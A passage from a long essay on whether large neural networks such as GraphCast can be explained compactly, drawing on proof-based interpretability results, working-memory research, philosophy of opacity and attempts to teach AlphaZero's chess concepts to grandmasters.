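A similar curve exists for theories of a network $f$. For each tolerated error $\varepsilon$, it gives the length of the shortest theory $g$ that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ over the chosen scope. For GraphCast, "Tomorrow will be like today" lies at one end of the curve and a full description of the network at the other. If the curve falls steeply as $\varepsilon$ grows, a few pages could capture most of what GraphCast does. If GraphCast instead resembles Lillicrap and Kording's view of Go, every improvement in accuracy will add another volume to the theory.

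The size of even the full description depends on the precision of the parameters. GraphCast's parameters take up 147 megabytes at 32 bits each, 73 at 16 and 37 at 8, and each version computes a slightly different function. Researchers therefore always interpret a network at a particular precision. If rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 8 hardly changed the forecasts, a theory would not need to explain the half of the 73 megabytes that rounding removed.

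### Measuring the trade-off with proofs

Nobody has drawn this curve for GraphCast, but researchers have measured something similar on very small networks. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

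The group then worked out how the networks do it. A transformer's attention step determines how much each item in the input counts towards the output. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The network then copies that number.

Gross and colleagues tested how good this explanation is by using it to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. They could skip cases that the explanation made unnecessary to check, but they had to assume the worst about everything it left out.

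| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Use the network's overall structure and ignore the order of the numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the way attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without a refinement for parts that barely vary | 34.9% | about 2 million |

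A little understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduction in length is much smaller and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The last two rows show that knowing more can also improve the guarantee at about the same length. Similarly, when Gross and colleagues compared networks, they found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for the networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

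The method measures a proof's length by the number of steps a computer has to carry out. "Run the network on every input" is a short instruction, but it counts as the longest proof, so a description that is short but takes many steps to carry out gets no credit for being short. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

Small leftover errors were the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues replaced several parts of a network with simpler approximations, the true error stayed small, but the upper bound they could prove on it was orders of magnitude larger. They had no short argument to show that the separate errors were not all in the same direction. They suspect that often no such argument exists that a person could follow.

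Later work has met the same obstacle. The network in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) adds numbers the way hours are added on a clock, and part of it approximates an integral by adding up the areas of thin boxes. This description of that part is off by 3 to 5 per cent, but the quick proof gives upper bounds on the error of only 48 to 70 per cent.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate such proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared dictionary of features. Errors pass from layer to layer according to

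$$e_l \le c_l\, e_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $e_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $c_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an earlier error, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that the layer adds. If each of 16 layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for an early error growing 65,536 times, even if this never happened in practice. The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters, nearly as many as GraphCast. They gave meaningful guarantees for single layers but not for the whole model.

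The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has measured more directly how large a network people can fully understand. Its *AlgZoo*, from 2026, is a collection of tiny networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC explains a network by calculating its accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples, and counts how many bits of information the explanation has to take from the weights without explaining them. The count was about 40 bits for a network with 10 parameters, which ARC considers fully understood. ARC more or less understands a network with 32 parameters.

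ARC tried and failed to fully explain a network with only 432 parameters. It identified what 5 of the 16 neurons compute and used the idea to build a better network by hand, with 99 per cent accuracy against the original's 95.3. But ARC could not calculate the original's accuracy as efficiently as by running the network on random examples. GraphCast has about 85,000 times as many parameters. ARC requires an explanation to account for nearly all of a network's success, which is a much stricter standard than a useful theory of GraphCast would need to meet. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a small network is easy to explain.

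### Short rules, unpredictable outcomes

A system can have a very short description and still be hard to predict. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a simplified layer of fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Here $x$ is the speed at which the fluid turns over, its sign gives the direction, and $y$ and $z$ describe temperature differences. The equations are chaotic. If two runs start almost identically, the gap between them grows about tenfold every 2.5 units of time, until the runs are unrelated. Each extra correct digit in the starting values therefore extends a useful forecast by only about 2.5 units of time.

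Chaos limits forecasts of a particular run, but it doesn't stop people explaining the system. Lorenz's equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so over a long run the fluid should spend half its time turning each way. This one-sentence argument explains a fact about the system's climate.

Computational irreducibility, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is a different obstacle. In an irreducible system, the only way to find out what happens is to carry out every step, even if the starting point is known perfectly. Chaotic systems don't have to be irreducible. Stein and Raidl illustrate chaos with the rule $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$. Starting from 0.51, ten steps lead to 0.530, while starting from 0.52 leads to 0.996. But this rule has a shortcut:

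$$x_n = \sin^2(2^n\theta), \qquad \text{where } \sin^2\theta = x_0$$

With this formula one can jump straight to the thousandth step, provided the starting value has enough digits.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from 2022, argues that large AI systems will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems often are. If so, the best way to predict what such a system will do is to run it, and studying its internal parts in detail may not be worth the effort. A commenter replied that some useful predictions are still possible without running the system. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, without running it, but someone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. The reply is convincing, and the post accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions of limited scope. The post also argues for irreducibility by analogy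 with biology and does not demonstrate it for any network.

GraphCast is some evidence that the weather is partly reducible. A typical climate model needs about 820 steps to simulate ten days, while GraphCast needs forty. Many of the intermediate steps are unnecessary at GraphCast's level of accuracy.

If GraphCast is chaotic, magnifying small differences as the atmosphere does, even a very good theory of it will eventually produce different weather from the network's. A fair test would therefore compare the theory with the network over single steps or short forecasts, or compare the statistics of their long runs.

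Something can also have no short description but be predictable on average. For example, the positions of the molecules in a gas have no short description, but the gas's pressure is easy to predict without them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to calculate the average output of simple networks with random weights, using less computing than running them on many examples would take. This is possible even though, by the counting argument, truly random weights are almost certainly incompressible. Trained networks are harder, and according to the paper, a similar calculation for them would probably need information from the training process. Incompressible weights therefore do not by themselves rule out a compact theory of a large network's average behaviour.

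### Building a system that prefers short theories

Instead of looking for a short theory inside a finished network, engineers could build a system that looks for short theories from the start. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system of this kind, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain data, and a neural network would use the theories to answer questions. The system would weigh theories by Bayes' rule:

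$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{theory}) \times P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})$$

The first factor on the right favours compact theories. In a simple version, each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so if one theory is ten bits longer than another, the data must be about a thousand times more probable under the longer theory for the two to end up equally probable.

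Bengio and colleagues expect this preference to produce theories that people can read. The theories should break a complicated subject into many simple causes, each involving few variables, much as those of human scientists do. Limited computing power should help too. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but solving them takes too much computation, so a system with limited computing power would favour the approximate theories of chemistry. This also partly answers the worry about logical depth, because such a system would avoid theories that take too long to use.

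Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their proposal. The theories may be readable, but the network that applies them will often give precise answers that "remain uninterpretable". They compare the network to a physicist who knows the laws of fluids but judges by intuition how water will flow. They also say that, as a last resort, the system could specify the parameters of an ordinary learned predictor where no compact theory fits.

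That last resort might be needed often. Preferring compact theories helps only if one exists, and clouds may not have one that is accurate enough. That depends on measured errors, which "Can a trained network be replaced by an equation?" examines. A compact theory may also be unreadable, as Gambhir and colleagues' example of the random-number generator shows. Bengio and colleagues' best evidence is the history of science, but scientists chose their theories partly because other people could understand them. A machine that selects for short theories might not also select for ones people can understand.

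### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott are much more pessimistic about networks that already exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay on the site AI Frontiers, they point out that the weights of the most advanced AI models take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could grasp might have to fit into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They think such a reduction is unlikely and argue that if it were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. They also quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago.

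The gap is smaller for GraphCast, which is 73 megabytes, or about 1/14,000 of a terabyte. A kilobyte is also a very strict limit for an explanation, since scientists routinely learn theories that fill textbooks. How much of a theory they can use at once depends on memory, which the next section discusses.

Being able to explain a model also doesn't necessarily mean that it could have been smaller. An approximate explanation can be short without being able to replace the model. The one-line energy balance is such an explanation for the climate. Many large networks can be made smaller, though. In one case, researchers predicted the rest of a network's weights from 5 per cent of them. A network may need to be large to learn, even if what it has learned would fit into a smaller one.

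Hendrycks and Hiscott's better argument is that compression keeps the main patterns and drops the rare exceptions, which are often where the risks lie. A theory of GraphCast, for example, could have a tiny average error over the globe and still be wrong about hurricanes, which cover little of the Earth at any time. Giving extreme weather more weight in the measure of error, or setting a separate error limit for it, can guard against this, but usually makes the theory longer.

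Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics in general that networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves". Understanding them should therefore be easier than understanding living things, which biologists have not given up trying to do. Researchers can change any parameter in GraphCast and run the same storm again, but biologists cannot do this with an animal, nor can meteorologists with the atmosphere.

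This is a good reason to expect progress, but it doesn't address Hendrycks and Hiscott's main point. Being able to inspect everything makes a short description easier to find but has no effect on whether one exists. ARC could inspect all 432 parameters of its small network and still could not fully explain it. Potts accepts that current methods may fall short and treats this as a reason to look for better ones.

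Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explanations that are meant to be short, detailed and complete all at once. They still recommend studying patterns across many neurons, and point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule. Researchers could start to measure how much these three aims conflict for GraphCast by training smaller and smaller networks to copy its forecasts and recording how the error grows, separately for ordinary and extreme days. The size of each copy would be an upper limit on the size of the smallest theory with that error, even if nobody could yet understand the copy.

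## How much of an explanation can one person hold in mind?

A textbook-length theory of GraphCast would be far shorter than a list of the network's weights, but nobody can think about a whole textbook at once. Psychologists have measured roughly how much a person can think about at one time.

### About four chunks

Working memory keeps a few things in mind while a person uses them, such as the partial results of a sum. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven things in working memory. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed the later evidence and put the limit at three to five chunks, about four on average.

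A chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one. Twelve random digits are too many for most people to remember, but *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is only four chunks to anyone who knows the American emergency number and James Bond. Cowan's figure applies when people cannot rehearse the items or combine them into larger chunks, and it is an average over different kinds of material. People can recall about eight digits or six words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

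Grouping items on the spot helps a little. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed 61 adults short sequences of colours, symbols, shapes and positions on a grid, then asked them to reconstruct each sequence in order. When there were twelve items, in four sets of three, people remembered about 4.6. They could have remembered all twelve if they had turned every set into a perfect chunk.

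Chunks that a person already knows are more useful. *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance* found that long-term memory helps people remember meaningful objects better, with no increase in working memory itself. An experienced forecaster who recognises a type of storm on a map presumably has no more working memory than a beginner, but knows much more about each item in it.

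### Variables that depend on one another

Understanding an explanation also requires relating its parts to one another, which is harder than remembering them. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested how many variables people can relate at once. They asked 30 academics to complete partial descriptions of bar graphs so that the descriptions matched the graphs.

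The graphs showed interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Halford and colleagues chose interactions because people can't interpret them by looking at only some of the variables. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* describes a later task of this kind, about buying cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cakes than for carrot cakes. This is a two-way interaction. If the size of that difference depends on whether the cakes are iced, the interaction is three-way.

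Halford and colleagues found that academics were slower and less accurate on problems with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five. *How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) quotes one comment on the four-variable problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit. The sample was small, and the larger problems may also have been harder to read, since a graph of two-valued variables needs 16 bars for four variables and 32 for five.

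Mathematicians routinely calculate in five dimensions on paper, so Halford went too far in telling the university that people could not understand a five-dimensional world. Anyone with a pencil can even work out the size of a five-way interaction by subtracting the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtracting those in pairs, and continuing until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions of two numbers each, though the person may never grasp the whole pattern.

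*Planning Following Stroke* calls this approach segmentation. It also describes conceptual chunking, which recodes several variables as one. A speedometer, for example, turns distance and time into the position of a pointer. The disadvantage is that a driver can't tell from the pointer alone how speed depends on distance or time.

Notation and diagrams help people work with more than they can hold in mind. A written formula keeps the other terms available while a reader works on one of them, and a weather map reduces thousands of pressure readings to a few highs and lows. A computer can carry out the steps of a calculation and return only the result, but then the user doesn't see the steps.

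### Five variables in three terms

Grouping can make a formula with five variables easy to use. The rate at which a patch of tropical ocean gains heat is roughly

$$N = S(1-\alpha) + (L - \sigma T^4) - \lambda E$$

Here $S$ is the sunlight that reaches the surface, $\alpha$ is the fraction the water reflects, $L$ is the infrared radiation coming down from the air, $T$ is the water's temperature and $E$ is the rate of evaporation. The constants are $\sigma$, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant from the energy balance, and $\lambda$, the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.5 million joules.

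The three terms are the sunlight absorbed, the net gain of infrared and the heat lost to evaporation. Suppose they are 235, −59 and −116 watts per square metre, so the ocean gains 60. If $S$ is 250 and the reflected fraction rises from 0.06 to 0.12, the first term falls by 15, the others stay the same, and the ocean gains 45.

A reader can answer this question by thinking about two variables, without looking inside the other terms. A formula's difficulty therefore depends more on how many variables a reader has to consider together than on how many it contains. A learned formula for cloud cover, discussed in "Can a trained network be replaced by an equation?", also groups its variables into a few terms. But grouping can hide connections. Warmer water evaporates faster, so someone who asks about a change in temperature has to consider the second and third terms together.

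A neural network could learn the same relationship from examples. A modest one, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, would have 4,609 parameters. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that anyone can inspect all of a network's weights but generally can't interpret them in terms of the system the network models. In the ocean network, each neuron in the first hidden layer would combine all five variables, and each neuron in the second would combine the outputs of the whole first layer. No group of weights would have to correspond to "sunlight absorbed".

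To find the effect of the extra reflection by hand, a person would have to work through the network twice, doing 4,480 multiplications each time. At ten seconds per multiplication, this would take about 25 hours. If the network had learned well, the answer would again be a fall of about 15, but the person still wouldn't know why.

### Using a readable model

People who can follow a formula may not use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, whose formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

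In the first experiment, each of the 1,250 participants saw a model with two input variables, a model with eight, or no model. Some of those with a model saw its formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. For typical apartments, everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between the groups with a model came from how the experimenters presented it.

People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-variable model. On typical apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, though they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

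The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for how unusual that combination is. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake no worse than those who didn't. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants were warned that the combination of rooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected less than those who didn't, but with it the two groups did not differ significantly.

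The effect may also have arisen because people in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before they gave their own price. Those who understood the formula would have guessed too high, as the model did, and may have stayed close to that number. The fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the effect remained, so guessing first can't be the whole explanation.

Too much information also seemed to do harm. In the first two experiments, people who saw the full eight-variable formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, and their own prices were the least accurate. This fits the measurements of working memory, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the pattern only after the experiments.

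The participants were members of the public making quick judgements, whereas a climate modeller may study one parameterisation for months. The experimenters also had more time, and they used the formula to design the odd apartment, because they could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. A readable model may therefore be most useful to someone looking for cases where it will fail.

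### Opaque to one person or to everyone

The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguishes epistemic opacity that a person could overcome from essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person X if it is "impossible, given the nature of X", for X to know all the steps that matter. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes this definition.

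Some opacity is easy to remove, at least in principle. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. Outsiders can't examine it because it is proprietary, but its owner could publish it. A century-long climate simulation would remain opaque even if published, because a person checking one grid point per second would need nearly two million years to get through it.

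People's memory, time or capacity for certain kinds of thought could limit what they can understand. Memory is not the main obstacle, because people can write things down. All the parameters of the ocean network would fit on about ten pages, and a patient person could follow every step of its calculation.

Time is a much bigger obstacle for GraphCast. It uses each of its parameters at tens of thousands of places on the globe in a single six-hour forecast step. Working through that step by hand, at ten seconds per multiplication, would take well over 400,000 years. Humphreys also had this kind of problem in mind when he introduced epistemic opacity in 2004, writing that in many simulations "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection".

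But his definition covers only the steps that matter, and a compact theory could show that most steps don't. The same computation would then stop being opaque, even though human intelligence and lifespan hadn't changed. Nobody has ruled out such a theory for GraphCast, so it is too early to call the network essentially opaque.

The person who spent 25 hours on the ocean network had enough paper and time but still could not explain the answer, because they had no interpretation of the intermediate numbers. Doboszewski and Elder prefer a definition of opacity that covers this case. The philosopher Eric Winsberg applied it to climate models in 2018. Under this definition, a model is opaque to the extent that its users and developers do not understand why it succeeds or fails, however many steps it has. Whether people could always learn the concepts they lack is a separate question, discussed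 in "Could a network use concepts that no human can learn?"

### What a community can understand

No single person understands all of a large climate model, but its developers include specialists in areas such as radiation, clouds and the ocean. Ratti argues that scientists keep control of a tool partly through what he calls tracing, which requires that "one or more scientists" can follow how the tool works in terms their field accepts. If different scientists can do this for different parts, a climate model meets the condition fairly well.

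However, having all the knowledge somewhere in the community isn't enough to explain a result. The groups in the 1989 model intercomparison had that knowledge between them, but could explain few of the differences between their models. Carrying out a calculation together isn't enough either. In 1922 the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson imagined a hall where 64,000 people would calculate the world's weather by hand. They could have produced a forecast that none of them could explain.

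A community can reasonably claim to understand a model when its members can answer questions about the whole by exchanging answers about the parts. With the misplaced cap on ice particles in CESM2, for example, the group that simulated the last ice age didn't need to know everything the specialists in Arctic clouds knew, because they could take in the finding that the cap was out of date as a single chunk.

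This works less well when many parts interact. Ten parameterisations form 45 pairs and 252 groups of five, and a specialist in one of them may know little about the others. A team could still measure a five-way interaction with 32 runs of the model, one for each combination of old and new versions of the five parameterisations. But the person who then had to explain the result would face the same limits as Halford's academics.

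Dividing up a neural network is harder still. If a hundred people split GraphCast's parameters equally, each would receive 367,000 numbers and nobody would have a subject to specialise in. Specialists could divide the work only if researchers found parts of the network with recognisable functions, and those parts affected one another in just a few ways.

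## Could a network use concepts that no human can learn?

Researchers might locate the working parts of GraphCast and still not recognise what any of them does. People can usually learn a concept they lack, as medical students learn to see a tumour in what first looks like a grey blur. But a network might also use concepts that nobody could learn.

### Machine concepts and alien concepts

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi give this worry a precise form in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They write $C_M$ for the concepts a machine can use and $C_H$ for those its human interpreter understands. The set $C_M \setminus C_H$ then contains every concept that the machine has and the person lacks. Many of these may only be unfamiliar, and a good explanation would move them into $C_H$. The alien concepts are the rest:

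$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

An alien concept is one that affects what the network does and that no translation into human terms would make comprehensible. A strange pattern of activations doesn't qualify if it has no effect on the forecast.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a network uses a concept. If certain activations in GraphCast stand for a hurricane, they should carry information about whether there is one. Deleting that information should make the forecast worse. Copying those activations into the ones for a calm day should make the network forecast as if the day were stormy.

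The deletion test works even on a pattern that nobody can name, so researchers could show that a concept matters before they understand it. Showing that no human can learn the concept is much harder, because researchers today would be just as baffled by a concept that people will understand in ten years.

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is, in its strong version, the view that people can understand "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence". The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Both versions apply only to an intelligence with "implicit explanatory knowledge", meaning learned structure that lets it handle new cases, rather than memorised answers. The intelligence must also belong to "some explanatory complexity class", a term they leave for others to define.

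They offer the principle as a conjecture, say they give no arguments for its truth, and invite others to prove or refute it. But they argue that mechanistic interpretability requires at least the weak version to be true.

The strong version is hard to test because the class is undefined. If researchers found a network that nobody could understand, a defender could always reply that the network belonged to a higher class than humans do.

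### The argument from universality

There is still a case for optimism that people could learn a network's concepts. The world has regularities, and a network that can forecast weather it has never seen must have captured some of them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* also cites a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into smaller functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. On this argument, no single step is too complicated for a person to understand, so anything in GraphCast that people could not learn would have to lie in how the steps combine.

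In principle, a person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough time can also carry out every calculation that GraphCast performs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that a single machine, with the right program, can imitate every other machine of the same general kind, and a person can do the same by hand, very slowly.

The physicist David Deutsch similarly argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can understand anything that any mind can. Minds differ in speed and memory, but people can extend both with machines. In his view, saying that part of the world is beyond us even with such help amounts to saying that it has no explanation, which is no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

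The step from computing to explaining is by far the weakest. Turing defined a computing machine exactly, but nobody has defined an explainer as precisely. Universal computation guarantees only that a person could work out the answer. Someone who spent 25 hours working through the small ocean network by hand would get the right answer and still not know the reason for it. Deutsch believes that people find reasons by guessing and criticising their guesses. This has worked very well in science, but nobody has proved that it must always work.

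### An explanation longer than a life

Strong optimism, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, holds that people could understand the machine "given sufficient time" and the help of concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. An obvious objection is that an explanation that takes a thousand years to absorb is useless, even if people could understand it in principle.

This problem is more serious for larger networks. GraphCast's weights would fill about sixty 500-page books. A specialist who mastered ten dense pages every working day would need 12 years to learn a text of that length, and little more than a year to learn a theory a tenth as long. At the same pace, a terabyte of weights would take about 160,000 years, and a theory a thousand times shorter would still take 160 years.

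The objection is therefore strong against optimism about the largest models, unless theories of them are extremely short, but weak when applied to GraphCast. To be useful, the principle would need a time limit, such as a few years of study by a specialist, and an argument that concise explanations exist. The present version assumes much of what is in dispute by listing such explanations among the aids that people would have.

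### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that a mind can be "cognitively closed" to a property, meaning that the mind's ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He thought that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn complicated mazes, but it will never learn one whose rule is to turn right at every prime-numbered fork.

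Chomsky expects human mysteries for a biological reason. Inborn structure lets children learn a language quickly from little evidence, but it would also make some other conceivable languages unlearnable. If people have a comparable inborn ability for science, it should have comparable limits. Other animals have such limits, and it would be surprising if humans were the only exception.

That is a good reason to doubt strong optimism, but the rat is a poor guide to human limits. Unlike rats, people can write things down and teach each other arithmetic, and over centuries they have built concepts that nobody had to begin with, such as the square root of a negative number. The distinction also gives no way to tell a mystery from an unsolved problem.

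Even if the human mind is closed to some things, it may not be closed to anything in GraphCast. McGinn argued that neither introspection nor studying the brain could reveal the property that explains consciousness. Researchers can read and alter every activation in GraphCast and see how the forecast changes. They may lack an idea that would make sense of the activations, but McGinn gives no reason to think they could never have it.

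### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that they cannot accurately explain, and others whose explanations people cannot understand. For example, a network might approve or refuse a mortgage using a hundred facts about the applicant. A full explanation lists all the facts and weights, which is just a copy of the network. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

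Yampolskiy defines both kinds of failure in terms of explanations that are 100 per cent accurate. By that standard, the one-line energy balance does not explain the Earth's temperature. Even in the mortgage case, two of the 100 facts can be enough to explain the decision. If those two add six points to the applicant's score and the other 98 together could never subtract more than four, the two settle the decision, and someone can check this.

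Yampolskiy also appeals to the counting argument, which doesn't settle the question for trained networks. Another of his arguments is that no one has ever had an IQ above 250, so concepts that require a higher IQ are out of reach. But IQ ranks people against each other. A score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average on the usual scale, so fewer than one person in $10^{23}$ would score that high, however much people in general could understand.

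The trade-off between length and accuracy is real, but how severe it is varies from system to system. Yampolskiy accepts that programs that play tic-tac-toe are fully explainable, and makes the argument about superintelligent systems that act in unrestricted domains. A weather model is very different from both kinds of system.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Arguments from principle don't settle this question, but one group has gathered evidence by trying to teach people a network's concepts. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero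 has and people lack.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and searched for a direction $v$ in the activations that satisfied

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for a worse one. They wanted a $v$ with few non-zero entries, so that it would stand for a single idea.

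The next two stages removed more than 98 per cent of the candidates. The group first tested whether an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the finished one, could learn each concept from example positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

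The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried to find the best continuation unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
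|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the enemy king, then retreats it. Several moves later it gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is a bad trade by the usual piece values, but gets the better position. Without the earlier provocation, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster had instead put the bishop on a natural developing square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of the four afterwards.

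Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned only to look for strange moves. When the group taught a network, they could compare its progress with that of a copy trained on randomly chosen positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

I would be a mistake to read the result as showing that AlphaZero has no alien concepts.

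If there are concepts that no human can learn, they could have been among the candidates that the first filter removed, since it kept only what another network could learn from examples. The five concepts without improvement don't show much either, because each had so few puzzles. The study does support the claim that some concepts beyond current human knowledge are learnable, but the learning was limited. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what unites the examples of the queen-sacrifice concept, so a player may be able to use it even though nobody can state it.

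Results from a different chess network are less encouraging. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the experiment shows only that these representations are unfamiliar, because it tested for concepts people already have and didn't try to teach anyone new ones.

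### Reading proofs that AI wrote

In mathematics, AI systems now write out their reasoning for people to read. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result through two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which are identical except that some terms in the determinant have a minus sign. The determinant can be calculated quickly using only addition and multiplication, and the proofs show that the permanent cannot.

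A day later, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson outlined both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He describes them, "from what little I understand so far", as an elaborate kind of compression followed by diagonalisation, a technique that dates from 1891. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and comes with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. When 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) appeared that week, no mathematician had yet gone through the proofs.

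Some proofs have always been hard to understand at first. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls checking every step of a human proof as a student in 1985 but being unable to explain the intuition behind it when asked. Fortnow really understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, found that most of the AI-written papers OpenAI released in October were hard to read even for experts, but expects people to understand them eventually and write clearer versions. This has begun to happen. Aaronson mentions three researchers who verified and then simplified an AI system's ideas for a faster algorithm on networks of connected points.

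All this is only modest evidence for weak optimism, because the systems learned from human mathematics and wrote for human readers, so their concepts were likely to be close to ours from the start. GraphCast learned from atmospheric data and was not trained to explain its forecasts, so its concepts may be less like ours.

### Why the climate may be harder than chess

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because checking whether a concept is useful is easier in chess than at the frontiers of science. Researchers can check a grandmaster's answer against AlphaZero's at once. A forecaster who learned a concept from GraphCast could test it on next week's weather, but nobody can check an answer about the climate of 2100 for decades.

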